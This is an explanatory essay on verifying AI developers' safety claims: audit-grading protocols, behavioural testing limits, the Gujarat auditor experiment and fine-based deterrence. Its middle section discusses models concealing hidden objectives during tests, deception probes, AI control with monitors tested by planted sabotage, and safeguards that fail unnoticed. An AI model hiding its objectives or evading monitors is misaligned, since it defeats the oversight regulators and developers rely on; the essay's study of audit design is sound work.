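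An accurate audit of one product can also mislead readers about the company as a whole. A developer may control its public chatbot tightly while its staff use a stronger internal model with fewer safeguards, or it may give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to examine the whole company and to attach conditions to their findings, so that a finding lapses when the system changes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have experience of auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

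### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Extensive access is of little use if the auditor has the same blind spots as the system it is checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on the auditor's independence, the tools it shares with the audited system, and the quality of the evidence. The protocol is for audits of AI agents, including audits by other agents.

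| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | Same model, prompts, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records whose fingerprints outsiders hold |
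| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI component | Records made in sealed hardware or with a proof of the calculation |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for independence, tools and evidence. In the paper's example, a regulator appoints the auditor, so the audit gets a 3 for independence. But the auditor uses the developer's own model to do the checking and relies on the system's self-reported logs, so the audit gets 0 for tools, 0 for evidence and 0 overall.

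Shared tools matter because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ with one another, the reviewers are worth only

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cited a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, so even an unlimited number of such judges would provide less information than 2.3 independent ones. A regulator that had nine models re-score its transcripts and counted the results as nine independent votes would greatly overestimate its evidence.

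The argument for grading an audit by its lowest score is that a dishonest developer needs only one weakness. An auditor under the developer's control will approve any figure, a checking model with the same blind spots as the developer's model will miss the same problems, and altered logs can support any claim. An average would hide the weakness, since an audit graded 3, 3 and 0 would score 2.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule by calculating how well an audit with each of the 64 possible combinations of grades would detect four kinds of fault in an agent that checks invoices. They multiplied the chance that the auditor reports a fault by the chance that its tools catch it, and scored the audit zero for any fault its evidence could not reveal. The table shows each audit's result for the fault it detects worst.

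| Audit | Grades (independence, tools, evidence) | Minimum | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated tools, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, unrelated tools, sealed hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
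| Grade 2 throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Grade 3 throughout | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, such as a 60 percent chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and don't predict how any real audit would perform. Within the model, taking the minimum grade overrated an audit in 27 percent of the combinations, compared with 92 percent for the average. Multiplying the grades overrated an audit in only 16 percent, but underrated it more often than taking the minimum did.

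Using the minimum of the three grades can also rank audits wrongly. The internal team with unrelated tools has a minimum of 1 but does better than the audit graded 2 on all three scales. Of two audits with a minimum of 1, one detects 0 percent and the other 51.6 percent. The scales have no common unit, so a 1 for independence need not be as bad as a 1 for evidence, and splitting one level of a scale in two would change some grades even if the audits stayed the same. The minimum is therefore justified as a warning that an audit has a serious weakness, but not as a measure of how good the audit is or as a legal pass mark. A regulator should ask for all three grades, as the protocol requires.

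The zero in the example also depends on an AI system doing the checking. A person who re-scores transcripts by hand doesn't share a model with the developer, and the calculations leave out anything human auditors find on their own. But that person would still depend on the developer's logs.

A record can get the top grade for evidence and still be incomplete, since a fingerprint can be valid even if it covers only half a file. One company applied the protocol to its own checks of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to state for each important record whether the reading was complete, which population it came from and what they excluded.

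### What tests of behaviour cannot rule out

An auditor who sees only a model's behaviour may be unable to verify some claims about it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argued that one such claim is that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during a test can produce the same transcripts as a model that never had one, so an auditor can't tell the two apart from the transcripts.

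Suppose a regulator believes there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass the tests, a pass leaves the chance at 2 percent, however many tests there are. If the tests would expose it 40 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.2 percent. Passing is therefore evidence against a hidden objective only to the extent that models are bad at hiding one, and nobody knows how bad the most capable models are at this.

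Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and compared the access each one's evidence requires with the access outside evaluators normally get. They call the difference the audit gap. They rated 16 instruments amber, meaning better access arrangements could close the gap, and three red, meaning evaluators lack the necessary access. The red ones were the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. Singapore's AI Verify was partly green because ordinary tests can check most of its claims. A United Nations resolution got no rating.

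The ratings are weak evidence. The text mentions four red rows, but the table has three, and the authors checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text. They recorded the same kind of access for SB 53 as for the AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk, yet rated one red and the other amber. They also read SB 53 as containing a claim that models have no hidden objectives, when the law requires summaries of risk assessments. Two months after the paper appeared, the European Commission gave itself the power to request model weights and inspect a running system, which narrows the gap in the EU.

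The strongest reply is that a regulator may not need to know whether a model has a hidden objective. Under an approach called AI control, the developer assumes the model has a harmful one and shows that safeguards would stop it from causing harm, for example by testing its monitors with planted sabotage. Seth and Sankarapu answered that this limits risk only while the safeguards work, and that some laws concern the model itself. But the reporting laws in California and New York mainly concern risk, and strong safeguards can reduce risk whatever the model's objective. The approach's main weakness is that safeguards can fail unnoticed, as when Anthropic at first missed its models' unintended internet access.

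Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern, such as one associated with deception, in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that checked 100,000 answers would catch about ten deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. Someone would still have to read the flagged answers to tell which were deceptive.

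Seth and Sankarapu proposed a pilot in which an outside verifier repeats three internal tests in sealed hardware. One uses a probe, another disables parts of the model to see if its behaviour changes, and the third compares the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum standards, and the verifier would publish the result even if the tests failed. Seth and Sankarapu thought that probes and smaller versions of the second test were feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full tests were not yet practical for the largest models. They conceded that a probe can give repeatable results without detecting what matters for safety.

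### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should appoint and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. By law, auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and plants could be closed. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

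Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
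3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within about ten days.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

The other plants kept the old system. The researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants as well. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

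The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the new system. Average pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the fall as 28 percent. Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

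Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argued that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor still profits from a reputation for leniency even if someone repeats some of its readings. Some false reporting also continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported too many plants as just below the limit.

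A similar system for AI would assign accredited auditors to developers at random, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team re-score a fifth of the transcripts. It would be harder to run than Gujarat's, which had 42 audit firms in the first year. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and many of those have worked with the developers. Gujarat's engineers could re-measure a chimney using a standard procedure, but AI evaluators often disagree about which harness to use. Truthful reports would also give developers little reason to change if the regulator did nothing with them. Gujarat's regulator acted on violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants that later submitted audits.

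### When a penalty deters

Gujarat's old system had harsh penalties, but auditors had little reason to expect that anyone would catch them. A developer that cares only about money will report honestly if

p × F > G

To deter misreporting, the penalty has to exceed the gain from misreporting divided by the chance of detection. If 5 percent of units are misstated, checking five at random has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one misstatement, so the penalty has to be about 4.4 times the gain. With 59 random checks, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. If only 1 percent of units are misstated, five checks require a penalty of about 20 times the gain.

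If the developer also has to give up the gain when caught, the penalty at a 23 percent chance of detection can fall to about 3.3 times the gain. But if regulators can prove a violation in only half the cases they detect, the chance of a penalty drops to 11.5 percent, and the penalty must be 8.7 times the gain if the developer keeps the gain. California's good-faith exemption makes violations harder to prove.

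The maximum fines are much higher in the EU than in California or New York. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu wrote that the state had dropped civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table applies these limits to one violation by an invented company with an annual turnover of €20 billion or $20 billion.

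| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at 23% detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €138 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $230,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $230,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $690,000 |

Suppose an honest report would delay a product by a month and cost the company 300 million in profit. The EU's maximum fine would deter misreporting if the chance of detection were above 50 percent. The maximum fine in California or New York would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. Either state's maximum fine would be less than the price of two or three AAL-1 audits, using the upper estimate of what an audit costs.

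Besides a fine, a developer caught filing a false report could lose customers, face lawsuits or, in the EU, have to keep its model off the market. These consequences could hurt it much more than a state fine, but they also depend on someone discovering that the report is false.

Employees can make a false report more likely to be discovered, particularly when it leaves out runs that the developer never listed. If a random sample has a 23 percent chance of exposing a false report and an employee independently has a 20 percent chance of revealing it, the combined chance is about 38 percent, and the penalty needed to deter false reporting falls from 4.4 to 2.6 times the gain. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report certain dangers, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Brundage and colleagues suggested going further by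 paying bounties to whistleblowers, including for evidence of computing power that a company has not accounted for. Bounties would help most when many people know the secret, and least when only two or three employees saw the unreported test.

### Who should verify in the United States

American proposals differ on whether government staff, private auditors or evaluators inside the companies should do the checking. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced models. Developers that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The fines would reach the 300 million in the example above within 300 days, so violating the rule would be worthwhile only if the violation ended sooner or the company expected to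 escape detection.

Brundage and colleagues preferred private auditors because they doubted that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and flexibility. To keep the auditors honest, they proposed a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the body's standards. They also wanted rules against companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Gujarat's experience supports that condition and suggests applying it at the lower levels too.

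A third arrangement is to embed third-party evaluators in the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees could see abandoned runs and internal models that a visiting auditor would miss. In that respect they would come close to AAL-3. But if the company selects them, pays them and can end the arrangement, they would score at most 2 for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Daily contact with staff may also make it harder for them to report bad news.

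Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, so F in the deterrence condition is zero apart from reputational damage, and better detection can't make up for that.
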